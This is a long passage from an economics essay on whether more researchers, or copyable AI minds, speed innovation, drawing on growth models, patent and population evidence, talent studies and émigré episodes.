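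More lines of innovation can also slow progress. In the same worked case, a 10% subsidy for creating new products lowers long-run growth by about 0.43 percentage points. The subsidy attracts more firms, which leaves each with less profit and less reason to improve its product.

### Would fewer products be better?

In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Philip Trammell points out that nearly all product-proliferation models have a much stranger implication. Growth in these models is steady when the population is fixed because researchers don't spread themselves over ever more products. People can do without new products as long as they get enough of the old ones. But in that case, society could also reduce the number of products and put more researchers on each.

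Suppose the million researchers work on 2,000 lines, each improving by 2% a year. If they dropped all but 200 lines, each remaining line would have 5,000 researchers. If progress on a line is proportional to the number of people working on it, those lines would improve by 20% a year. With σ at 4, as in Aghion and colleagues' worked case, the loss of variety would at first reduce the value of what people consume to about 46% of its former level. But at 20% growth instead of 2%, people would make up the loss in less than five years and be further ahead every year after that.

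Cutting the range of products again would make growth faster still. Taken literally, most of the models imply that a society could reach infinite output in as little time as it liked by shrinking this range fast enough. But moving researchers takes time, and the number of products must be a whole number. Trammell thinks the gain would be enormous despite these frictions, and that some country, firm or charity would surely have pursued it by now. A later working paper, *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), estimates that returning permanently to the product variety of the early modern period would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in living standards.

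The models include a reason firms would not do this by themselves. Each innovator needs a small monopoly to recover the cost of research, and the easiest way to get one is to make something slightly different. Trammell gives brands of pencil as an example of variety that few people care about. This could explain some waste, but hardly a hundredfold loss.

Young's original model avoids the problem because adding researchers to a single product achieves very little. If a team ten times as large improved each line by only 2.2% a year instead of 2%, making up for the lost variety would take almost four centuries. Trammell finds some limit of this kind believable, since no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. The working paper, however, calls such severely diminishing returns "empirically questionable" and points out that assuming them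 almost rules out faster growth from a larger population.

This seems to me a strong objection to the claim that product proliferation is the main reason growth has not accelerated, though the number of lines may still grow with the number of researchers.

### When researchers choose the same direction

In Young's model, no two firms ever work on the same product, because each would earn less than it could by choosing a product of its own. Real researchers often don't know what others are doing. Suppose there are D promising directions, and each of R researchers picks one at random. The number of directions that at least one person explores is, on average,

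L = D × (1 − (1 − 1/D)^R).

With 100 directions, 100 researchers cover about 63 of them and 200 researchers cover about 87. Doubling the number of people raises coverage by only 37%, because many newcomers pick a direction someone has already taken.

This is one way to explain why the duplication parameter, λ, should be below 1. If the speed of progress is proportional to the number of directions covered, going from 100 researchers to 200 implies a λ of about 0.45. But λ is higher when the field is less crowded. Going from 10 researchers to 20 raises coverage from 9.6 directions to 18.2, which implies a λ of 0.93. The usual value of 0.75 fits a rise from 38 researchers to 76. It is therefore doubtful that a single λ applies to all fields and periods, even if researchers behave the same way everywhere.

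Duplicated work can still be useful. If two researchers work independently in the same direction and each has a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. The coverage example leaves this out, which makes the loss look larger than it is.

Researchers also don't choose at random. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members between rival approaches to a problem. If they all choose the approach most likely to work, they will all choose the same one, which may be bad for the community. For example, suppose ten chemists are trying to find the structure of a molecule. One method has a 60% chance of success if all ten use it and a 50% chance if five do. The other has a 30% chance if five use it. If the methods succeed or fail independently, splitting the group evenly gives a 65%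 chance that at least one works, compared with 60% if everyone uses the first method.

Kitcher suggested that selfish motives can help. When all ten chemists use the better method, each has a 6% chance of getting the credit. A chemist who switches to the neglected method, with a 10% chance of success, may well do better, even allowing for the risk that the others succeed first. Competition for credit can therefore spread researchers more evenly than chance would, which would bring λ closer to 1.

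But credit and money can also draw researchers to the same topics, as in the rush into AI that Lu and colleagues described. The amount of duplication therefore depends on rewards and on what researchers know about one another's work, as well as on their number.

The number of lines of innovation also depends on whether new directions appear. If the number of directions doubles along with the number of researchers, 200 people cover about 127 of 200 directions, which is twice the original 63. Duplication then gets no worse, and the number of lines grows in proportion to the number of people.

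### More combinations than anyone can test

New directions often come from combining existing ideas. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose faulty main mirror blurred its first images. Scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later used for early screening.

N ideas form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 1,000 ideas to 2,000 raises the number of pairs from 499,500 to 1,999,000. If a researcher can test 100 pairs a year, testing every pair within a year takes 4,995 researchers for 1,000 ideas and 19,990 for 2,000. If a society doubled both its ideas and its researchers, its 9,990 researchers could test only about half of the pairs in a year.

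Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model of growth in which new ideas come from combining existing ones. He compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to breed better ones. Successful crosses can be used in further crosses, and in the same way each successful new idea increases the number of possible combinations. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by people's ability to turn this abundance of possible ideas into usable ones than by their ability to come up with them.

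*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates how the limit on innovation changes from the number of untested pairs of ideas to the capacity to test them. In its example, 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, and 1% of pairs work, so testing them all adds 49 ideas. Those 149 ideas make 6,076 untested pairs, and testing those adds about 61 more ideas. Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds, but then the number of untested pairs jumps from 1.6 million to 153 million from one round to the next. At $1 million a test, the whole American economy of 2020 could have paid for only 21 million tests a year.

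The number of combinations that people test in a year is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

L = the smaller of a × R and the number of untested combinations,

where a is the number of combinations each researcher can test in a year. While ideas are scarce, extra researchers have nothing to test and open no new lines. Once ideas are plentiful, the number of lines grows in proportion to the number of researchers, just as it does with fixed teams. An explosion of possibilities does not by itself produce an explosion of lines.

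The number of possible combinations is now vast. The American patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed subclasses, which make over 11 billion pairs. If each patent tried one new pair, it would take almost 29,000 years to try them all at the 2019 rate of 390,000 patents a year. But most of these pairs are probably useless. The economist George Akerlof is said to have objected to such calculations by asking whether most combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite research showing that inventions from unfamiliar combinations are less useful on average but vary more, with more failures and more breakthroughs.

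Steady growth in Weitzman's model depends on a constant share of combinations being useful. Charles Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, instead lets ideas vary in quality and assumes that people use only the best one for each purpose, so improvements become rarer as technology advances. If quality follows a bell curve, about one new idea in two beats a technology of average quality, about one in six beats a technology one standard deviation above average, and about one in 3.5 million beats a technology five standard deviations above average. In Jones's model, the number of combinations grows fast enough to make up for this, because N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes. With 266 ingredients, there are about as many possible recipes as atoms in the observable universe.

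Nobody could test that many recipes one at a time. Jones replies that people can dismiss most bad ideas at once, as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves, and spend time only on the promising ones. If each combination took real effort to test, progress in his model would slow down. The benefit of more minds therefore depends partly on how well they can tell which combinations to ignore, and a count of researchers doesn't measure that.

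### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the phrase "the adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Nobody could have invented the desk lamp before the light bulb, but once there were light bulbs, the desk lamp was within reach. Kauffman is one of the authors of a model of technology built on this idea. In the model, which Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use to explain the Industrial Revolution, people make new goods by modifying or combining old ones. Any pair of goods has some chance of producing a new one, any group of three has a lower chance, and so on:

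new goods = p₂ × pairs + p₃ × groups of three + p₄ × groups of four + …

The larger groups matter more as the number of goods rises. A hundred goods form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Doubling the number of goods to 200 produces about four times as many pairs but eight times as many groups of three. Technology therefore changes very slowly for a long time and then takes off suddenly. Koppl and colleagues argue that the same process has been at work for at least 200,000 years and was certain to lead to a takeoff eventually. The process requires only people who tinker and notice what works, not patents or a profit motive. The model does not explain why the takeoff happened in Britain.

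The combinatorial model is also of little use for studying how the number of people affects innovation, because inventors are not a limiting input in it. Without such a limit, growth should have kept accelerating after the Industrial Revolution, but income per head in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady rate for a century. Weitzman's limit on testing could explain this, as could Jones's increasingly rare improvements. Teng, an economist at Yale, points out that there is little empirical evidence on combinatorial growth. The model's fit with history is suggestive, but many other theories also predict a long period of slow growth followed by a takeoff.

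### Patents in large cities

Perhaps people become more inventive when there are more of them to exchange ideas with, so that the number of lines grows faster than the number of people. The best-known evidence comes from cities. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), estimated that the number of new patents in American metropolitan areas rises with population to the power 1.27:

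patents = c × N^1.27,

where N is the population and c is a constant. A city with twice as many people would therefore have about 2.4 times as many patents, or about 21% more per person.

But the number of inventors rises almost as steeply, with an exponent of 1.25. Suppose a city of one million people has 1,000 inventors and 500 patents a year. On these estimates, a city of two million would have about 2,380 inventors and 1,206 patents, so both cities would have about half a patent per inventor. In *Invention in the City* (2007), Bettencourt, José Lobo and Deborah Strumsky likewise found that inventors in large cities were about as productive as those elsewhere. The number of patents thus grows faster than the population, but roughly in proportion to the number of inventors, the skilled people relevant here.

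Large cities might have more inventors because city life turns people into inventors, or because inventors choose to live there. When an inventor moves from a small town to a large city, the number of inventions rises more steeply with city size, but the country has no more inventions than before. This is a serious problem for applying the figure of 1.27 to a whole country or the world, because the world can't attract inventors from anywhere else.

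Moving to a place with more inventors in their field seems to help inventors somewhat. Enrico Moretti's *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021) found that inventors produced more patents after such a move. This is better evidence of a real benefit than a comparison between cities, because it follows the same people. It shows that working near other inventors helps, but it doesn't show that a country with more inventors gets more from each of them.

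National figures give little sign of such an effect. Gilfillan was troubled to find that American patents per head had stayed constant between 1883 and 1933, although the market had grown and more people had technical training. The population more than doubled over that period, so patents per head would have risen by more than 20% if the figure for cities had applied to the whole country. Patents per trained person probably fell, since the share of people with technical training was growing. But inventors may have patented a smaller share of their inventions, so this is only weak evidence against increasing returns.

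### Data that could separate the four answers

The answers make different predictions about what happens when the number of researchers doubles.

| Assumption | Number of lines | Researchers per line |
|---|---|---|
| Each line needs a fixed team | Doubles | Stays the same |
| 100 researchers choose at random among 100 directions, then 200 do | Rises by 37% | Rises by 46% |
| Researchers test combinations of ideas | Stays the same if ideas are scarce, doubles if researchers are scarce | Doubles if ideas are scarce, stays the same if researchers are scarce |
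| Exchange of ideas makes everyone more inventive, with an exponent of 1.27 | Rises by 141% | Falls by 17% |

Patent counts alone can't decide between them. Jones notes that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Between 1950 and 1990, before legal changes led to a surge in patenting, the number of patents rose in 121 of 129 technology classes. Jones sees this as support for his combinatorial model, which in its simplest form predicts a constant number of patents per researcher. But fixed teams that each produced a steady flow of patents would lead to the same pattern. The same number of patents could also be spread over many lines or few, and a rising number need not mean faster progress if each patent is a smaller improvement.

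A better test would need to measure the number of distinct lines in each field, the number of people working on each line, and how fast each improves. Counting lines is the hardest part. Official patent classes have the same weakness as official lists of occupations, because a new line may not appear until somebody adds a category for it. Grouping patents or papers by the similarity of their text would avoid this, but the number of groups would depend on how similar two texts had to be to count as one line.

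Duplication is easier to observe. Researchers could check how often two teams apply to patent the same invention, or publish the same result, within a year or two of each other. If this happens more often as a field grows, newcomers are crowding into existing directions. If it happens no more often, and the number of people per line stays the same, the fixed-team assumption is more plausible.

One could test whether ideas or researchers are scarce by measuring how the success rate of new combinations changes as more people join a field. Suppose 100 researchers try 10,000 combinations a year, of which 100 work. If 200 equally able researchers try 20,000 and 200 work, the original 100 had lacked the time to test all the good combinations. If only 120 work, the newcomers are mostly trying combinations that the others had good reason to skip.

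All of these comparisons need a change in the number of researchers that is unrelated to how promising their field is. People tend to enter newly opened fields, so the numbers of researchers and lines of innovation would rise together even if neither caused the other. Sudden changes in immigration rules or university places would make better tests, especially if they affected some fields much more than others.

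## Is human talent really the scarce input?

If the supply of minds limits progress, places with more people should advance faster, at least where they cannot borrow inventions from elsewhere. But a populous society could still have too few people with rare ability, or have many able people whom it never trains.

### Population since prehistory

Kremer got around the problem of borrowed inventions by studying the world as a whole. His model assumes that for most of history, better technology led to more people and not to richer ones. Output is

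Y = A · p^a · T^(1−a),

where A is technology, p is population, T is the fixed amount of land and a is labour's share of output. Income per person falls as more people share the land. Population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so it settles at the number of people the technology can support. If land's share, 1 − a, is a third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

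Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate of g · p, where g is one person's research productivity. Putting the two parts together gives

growth rate of population = g · p / (1 − a).

A population twice as large should therefore grow twice as fast. This is explosive growth, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. If technology instead improved at a constant rate regardless of population size, we could not use that size to predict the population's growth rate.

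| Year | World population | Growth per year in the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.0% |

Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. This pattern of larger populations growing faster did not hold during the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and it has not held since the 1960s, as people have become richer and had fewer children. A fuller version of the model allows for this recent change.

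The early figures are partly guesswork, but a deeper problem is that population in this model measures both the number of inventors and the level of technology. The same history could therefore arise if each invention made the next one easier, as in the model of the adjacent possible, however many people there were. Kremer replied that technology advanced a great deal after the Second World War without its growth rate rising. That counts against the alternative, but also against the simplest version of his own model, since population was rising too. He could fit the modern data only by assuming that ideas get harder to find.

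Another objection is that a larger population can make people poorer, and poor people have less chance to invent. Kremer accepted that this might explain why India and China had produced little research for their size. If land's share of income is a third, a 1% larger population lowers income per person by about a third of 1%. Extra people would then slow technological progress only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income.

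Rising seas at the end of the last ice age provide a better test, because they separated regions that began with similar technology but had different numbers of people. After about 10,000 BC, the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island had almost no contact with one another.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
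| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars. The hunter-gatherers of mainland Australia ranked third and the Tasmanians, who had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, ranked fourth. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in the same order on both would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

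Those odds apply only if all other differences between the regions were random. A larger landmass also tends to have more climates and more plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. The model predicts the ranking better than it predicts population densities. When Kremer chose its parameters to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of his estimate of the actual figure.

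Contact seems to have mattered as well as population size. The sea separated Britain from the continent around 5500 BC, and Britain fell behind. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. This supports Ridley against Caplan, at least for small populations next to large ones.

### Small islands and small groups

The Tasmanians also lost technology. Archaeologists have found bone tools that people there once made and later stopped making. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained this with a model of imperfect copying. Everyone tries to learn a skill from the best practitioner. Most learners end up worse than the teacher, but a few do better by luck or insight, and a larger group is more likely to include one of those few. On average, the best person's skill changes in each generation by

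s · (0.58 + ln N) − d,

where N is the number of learners, d is how far a typical copy falls short and s is how much copies vary. The skill survives only if N is above e^(d/s − 0.58). If d is eight times s, that takes about 1,700 people. If d is nine times s, because the skill is harder to copy, it takes about 4,600. An island with about 4,000 people could therefore keep the easier skill and lose the harder one. Kremer's figures put the Tasmanian population at between 1,200 and 5,000.

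Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same relationship in the Pacific. Their *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) compared the tools that ten island societies used to get food from the sea. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times the population and about five and a half times as many kinds of tool, or roughly 24% more for each doubling of population. But the sample was small, and some societies did not fit the pattern. The Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000 people, had 19 kinds of tool, fewer than the 22 on Tikopia, which had 1,500 people.

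Maxime Derex and colleagues varied group size directly in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013). Players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 learned to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills. This is good evidence that Henrich's mechanism can work, although a short game with 16 players is very different from a society. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd found that partly connected groups produced more complex solutions than fully connected groups of the same size. Players who could all see each other's work tended to converge on the same approach.

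In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected using these models to explain prehistory. They argued that population size has a strong effect only under implausible conditions, such as that everyone can find and copy the most skilled person. If children mostly learn from their parents, a larger population makes much less difference. They also argued that the models' predictions conflict with archaeological evidence and with studies of recent hunter-gatherers, whose toolkits seem to depend more on their environment than on population size. A people may also give up a tool because they no longer need it.

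The critics seem right that population cannot be the main explanation for every change in the archaeological record. Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his model is about keeping skills that people pass on by demonstration. Societies with books, schools and machines are in much less danger of losing what they know, so the model is little help in judging whether a world of eight billion people would innovate faster with sixteen billion.

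### How much depends on rare ability?

Ability is hard to study because people usually notice it only after someone has achieved something. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, avoided this problem by starting with teenagers. They followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The competition gives school pupils six problems worth a total of 42 points, and this group scored an average of 16.

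Among people from the same country and year, each extra point scored was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Scores on the hardest problems were the best predictor of later careers. Gold medallists who earned a doctorate were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

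The fiftyfold figure rests on the roughly ten contestants, about 0.2% of the total, who won a Fields Medal. A high score might also have built confidence or helped contestants get into a better university, which Agarwal and Gaule could not test directly. They use "talent" to mean problem-solving capacity in the teenage years, whether it comes from nature or practice. The results therefore suggest that people capable of exceptional mathematics are rare at 18, but not that they were rare at birth. Mathematics may also be an extreme case, since it needs little equipment and olympiad problems resemble at least part of a mathematician's work.

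Differences like these matter when a country expands research. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates how far expansion lowered the average ability of US researchers. Between 1960 and 2017, the share of workers with a degree rose from about 10% to 37%, and the share who were researchers rose from about 0.6% to 1.35%, although a smaller share of graduates went into research.

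Ekerdt and Wu inferred researchers' ability from their earnings. Earnings among graduates became more unequal, as one would expect if universities had begun to admit a wider range of people. Ekerdt and Wu also compared people who changed jobs with people who did not, assuming that those who switched had only narrowly chosen their original line of work. Researchers who left had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people who had only narrowly chosen research were less able than the average researcher. Graduates who moved into research had earned about 20% more than graduates who stayed in other work. A model fitted to these patterns implies that researchers' average ability fell by 49%, almost entirely because more people went to university.

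The number of researchers grew by about 2.6% a year, increasing about 4.3-fold over the whole period. Average ability fell by about 1.2% a year, to 51% of its earlier level, so the increase was equivalent to having only about 2.2 times as many researchers of 1960 ability. Research effort adjusted for ability therefore grew by 1.4% a year. If technology grew at a steady rate throughout, falling ability explains about 45% of the decline in progress per researcher that Bloom and colleagues attribute to ideas getting harder to find.

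The adjustment also raises the forecast for long-run growth. With the duplication parameter at 1 and technology growing by 1.5% a year, it lowers the difficulty parameter from about 1.7 to 0.9. If population grew by 1% a year, income per person would then grow by 1.08% a year in the long run instead of 0.58%, because falling ability should stop slowing growth once the share of people in research stops rising.

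The weak point is the use of earnings, because Ekerdt and Wu assume that a wider range of ability caused the whole increase in earnings inequality among graduates. If new technology or changes in pay-setting caused some of it, ability fell by less than they estimate. They checked their estimate of how selective university education is against earlier research and found it similar.

A later version of the study, Ekerdt and Wu (2026), extends the period to 2021, puts the fall at 52.6% and adds evidence that does not depend on pay. Scientists and engineers in a group of Americans first surveyed in 1997 had lower and more varied scores on an armed forces aptitude test than those in a group first surveyed in 1979. Other workers' scores did not change in this way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also had about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started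 in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu point out that the burden of knowledge could have caused some of the decline in citations.

### Ability that never reaches research

Research might be drawing in less able people while more able ones never get the chance. Agarwal and Gaule found signs of this even among olympiad contestants. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and about half as likely to take one at a leading department. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. (These percentages are approximations from a logarithmic scale, and the true gaps are probably somewhat smaller.)

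If olympiad contestants from all poorer countries had produced as much as those from rich ones, the whole group would have had about 10% more publications and 17% more citations. That is a modest gain, but it covers only people who had already reached the olympiad. High-income countries had about 15% of the world's population and 64% of the gold medallists. If the rest of the world had produced gold medallists at the same rate per head, there would have been more than four times as many. This overstates the loss, because each country can send at most six contestants, even one as populous as China or India.

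Some contestants from poorer countries may have preferred better-paid work, or used the olympiad mainly to get into university. They might also have trained harder for the competition, so that their scores overstated their ability. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that they had gone into other academic subjects or visible jobs in industry, but couldn't rule out that many were doing valuable work elsewhere.

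Opportunity differs within rich countries too. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, by Bell, Chetty and colleagues, linked the patents of 1.2 million inventors to tax records. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. The gaps by race and sex were similarly large. Test scores in early childhood explained relatively little of these gaps. The differences between countries among the olympiad contestants were much smaller than tenfold, probably because the contestants had already overcome many of the obstacles that stop other children.

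Bell and colleagues found that exposure to innovation is part of the explanation. Children who grew up around inventors were more likely to become inventors, and to work in the same kinds of technology. The effect also depended on sex, with girls responding to the presence of women inventors. Better schools are unlikely to explain such a specific pattern, since a good school should help a child in many technologies. Role models and contacts are more plausible explanations. But early test scores are a crude measure of the ability to invent, so ability could still matter more than they indicate.

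Bell and colleagues found that women and people from poor families are as under-represented among inventors of highly cited patents as among inventors as a whole. If the most gifted people became inventors regardless of their exposure to innovation, and a lack of exposure put off mainly those who would have been mediocre, these groups would be less under-represented among the highly cited. Bell and colleagues concluded that there are many "lost Einsteins", people who would have made important inventions if they had encountered innovation as children.

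This seems to conflict with Ekerdt and Wu's finding that newcomers to research were less able than existing researchers. Both can be right if the expansion of universities mostly brought in people from families and places that already produced researchers. A country that drew on the lost Einsteins instead could expand research without lowering the average ability of its researchers, at least until it had found them. The scarce input would then be training and contacts more than talent, much as it may have been for the mechanics of the Industrial Revolution.

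### Two waves of émigrés

Sudden arrivals of highly trained people test more directly what extra minds achieve. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics from German universities, and many of them went to the United States. The Joint Data Center's *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* puts the number of academics at about 2,400, among roughly 133,000 German Jews who had fled by 1944.

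Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, studied the émigré chemists. Chemists usually patent their inventions, whereas much of the émigré physicists' work was secret. They compared American patents in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists, to allow for the general importance of German chemistry. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields.

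The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, which the chemists could hardly have chosen to suit American industry. They again found a substantial increase. Data on more than 500,000 inventors suggest that the émigrés attracted other researchers to their fields but did not make the inventors already there more productive.

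That makes the effect on American invention as a whole uncertain, because some of the newcomers to these fields would otherwise have invented something else. If two fields each produce 100 patents, and inventors responsible for 13.5 of them move from one field to the other, the field they join will have 31% more patents than the field they left (113.5 against 86.5), with no increase in the total. Total invention probably did rise, since the émigrés brought knowledge that few Americans had, but the 31% measures the difference between fields, not total growth.

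The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the 1990s had less encouraging results. More than 1,000 emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), NBER's summary of the research. In the paper itself, Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians whose work overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive. They were more likely to move to a lower-quality institution or stop publishing actively, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The émigrés' own work made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly enlarged the "mathematics pie".

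This is compatible with the earlier finding that Soviet results helped specialists, because that finding compared specialists' output with generalists'. The output of both groups could have fallen.

Universities have a limited number of posts for mathematicians, and journals have limited pages. Suppose a country has 1,000 posts and each mathematician writes two papers a year on average. Fifty émigrés arrive who can each write four a year, and they displace fifty people who would have written one each.

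| What is limited | Papers published per year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (universities create 50 extra posts) | 2,200 | +10% |
| Posts only | 2,150 | +7.5% |
| Journal space only | 2,000 | None |

In the last case the émigrés write 200 of the 2,000 papers that journals can print, so the existing mathematicians' output falls by 10% while the total stays the same. This is close to what Borjas and Doran found. They also found that the effect on a country depended partly on how closely its mathematicians were tied to the international market for publications, as one would expect if mathematicians were competing for space in the same journals.

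Fixed journal space would also hide some of the benefit. If journals replaced weaker papers with better ones, mathematics would advance faster without any increase in the number of papers. Alternatively, the Soviets may have already solved problems that Americans were working on, in which case both groups were trying to make the same discoveries. The scarce input would then have been unsolved problems within reach, at least in those subfields. Americans' moves to lower-quality institutions are consistent with a shortage of posts, but mathematicians who are repeatedly beaten to results may also end up in worse jobs.

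Chemists faced fewer limits of this kind, so newcomers had more room to join the émigrés' fields than they did in mathematics. Patent offices don't cap the number of patents they grant, and companies can hire more chemists if they expect to profit from what they invent. This probably explains much of the contrast, although the studies also measured different things. Moser and colleagues counted patents by all American inventors, including newcomers, whereas Borjas and Doran's main result concerned mathematicians who were already there. Neither large inflow of talent made the existing researchers more productive on average.

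We can't infer from either episode how much faster the world would progress with more scientists, because the émigrés were already scientists before they moved. The episodes do suggest that training more people would achieve little in a field that already has many capable applicants for each post, unless someone also paid for more posts.

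## Would machine minds speed up innovation, and does number or ability matter more?

A country can gain researchers raised elsewhere through migration, but increasing the number worldwide means waiting for people to be born and educated. The first argument for machine minds is that they would remove that wait.

### Minds that can be copied

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky uses a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* to think about advanced AI. One person walks in, and two identical people walk out with the same memories and skills. He assumes that each copy costs something to make. Some people are so hard to replace that many others spend their careers saving them time. One of his examples is the biologist Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for helping to invent the gene-editing method CRISPR. Some copies of Doudna could follow up the ideas she has no time for, and others could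 learn physics or computer science and work with the biologists.

Ekerdt and Wu estimated that the average ability of researchers halved as American research expanded. Copying would also avoid this decline. Copies of the researchers of 1960 would have been as able as the originals, and copies of the best would have raised the average.

Karnofsky expects the largest effect to come from a feedback loop like the one in Kremer's model, in which more people have more ideas and the extra output supports more people. The loop stopped when people began having fewer children as they grew richer, but the Duplicator would restart it. In his worked example, 100 people produce 100 units a year, every 10 units are enough to make one more copy, and the 100 people's ideas raise productivity by 5%. If productivity growth rises in proportion to the number of people, output grows by 15.5% in the first year,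 16.6% in the second and 17.8% in the third.

Karnofsky acknowledges that ideas may get harder to find. With a duplication parameter of 0.75 and a difficulty parameter of 2.4, growth in his example still speeds up, but only from 15.5% to 15.8% and then 16.1%. It speeds up because more productive people can afford to copy themselves faster. However, the example leaves out land, energy and everything else the copying machine can't copy, so it is a poor guide to how fast a real economy would grow.

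Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", and *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) starts from that phrase. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. Digital minds can take in and produce information faster, think faster, hold more in working memory and move from one computer to another. Developers can also copy them exactly, including what they have learned, and the copies can share their experience.

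Machine minds that could be copied exactly and share experience would greatly reduce the burden of knowledge, because a mind that can be copied has to learn a field only once. A developer could train one specialist, run as many copies as the work needs and halt them afterwards. Finer specialisation would no longer require training more people.

The number of AI copies could grow very quickly. According to Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these increase the amount of AI that people can run roughly tenfold each year. Ten years at that rate would bring a ten-billionfold increase, enough to turn each copy running today into more than one for every living person. Even if spending stopped growing, the cost of a fixed amount of AI work would fall at least fourfold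 a year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. Genewein and colleagues caution that more advanced systems may need much more computing power. Copies of the best systems could therefore multiply far more slowly than copies of today's.

Copies of a machine mind with the same memories and information might also all choose the same research direction, whereas researchers who choose at random at least spread over many. Developers would have to give the copies different assignments or training to spread them out.

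### Can many weak researchers replace one strong one?

The idea production function has a single term, R, for research effort. Economists usually treat R as a sum, in which someone who gets half as much done counts as half a researcher. Ekerdt and Wu's adjustment for ability works this way. If a strong researcher counts as 1 and a weak one as 0.01, a hundred weak researchers have the same effect as the strong one. The duplication parameter doesn't change this, because it applies to the total.

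Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects this assumption. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. He finds this implausible, and finds it no more plausible that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a much stronger one.

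How far numbers can make up for ability probably depends on the problem. If a weak researcher has a 1% chance of solving it, and 100 of them try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. With 500 it is 99%. But if the problem is beyond all of them, adding more researchers like them won't help. Someone also has to pick out the right answer from hundreds of wrong ones. Numbers should therefore help most where solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with mathematical proofs that a computer can verify.

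### The ceiling on research with unlimited AI labour

Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks. Capability (α) is the share of these tasks that AI can do; only people can do the rest. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. He holds the stock of computers fixed, so greater efficiency has the same effect as a larger AI workforce. Capability therefore roughly represents the ability of machine minds, and efficiency their number.

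The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is 0, the task with the least work limits the whole, as in Becker and Murphy's teams. Tadepalli's baseline is 0.61, which allows some substitution. If r is the amount of work on each task, total research is

R = (average of r^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1)).

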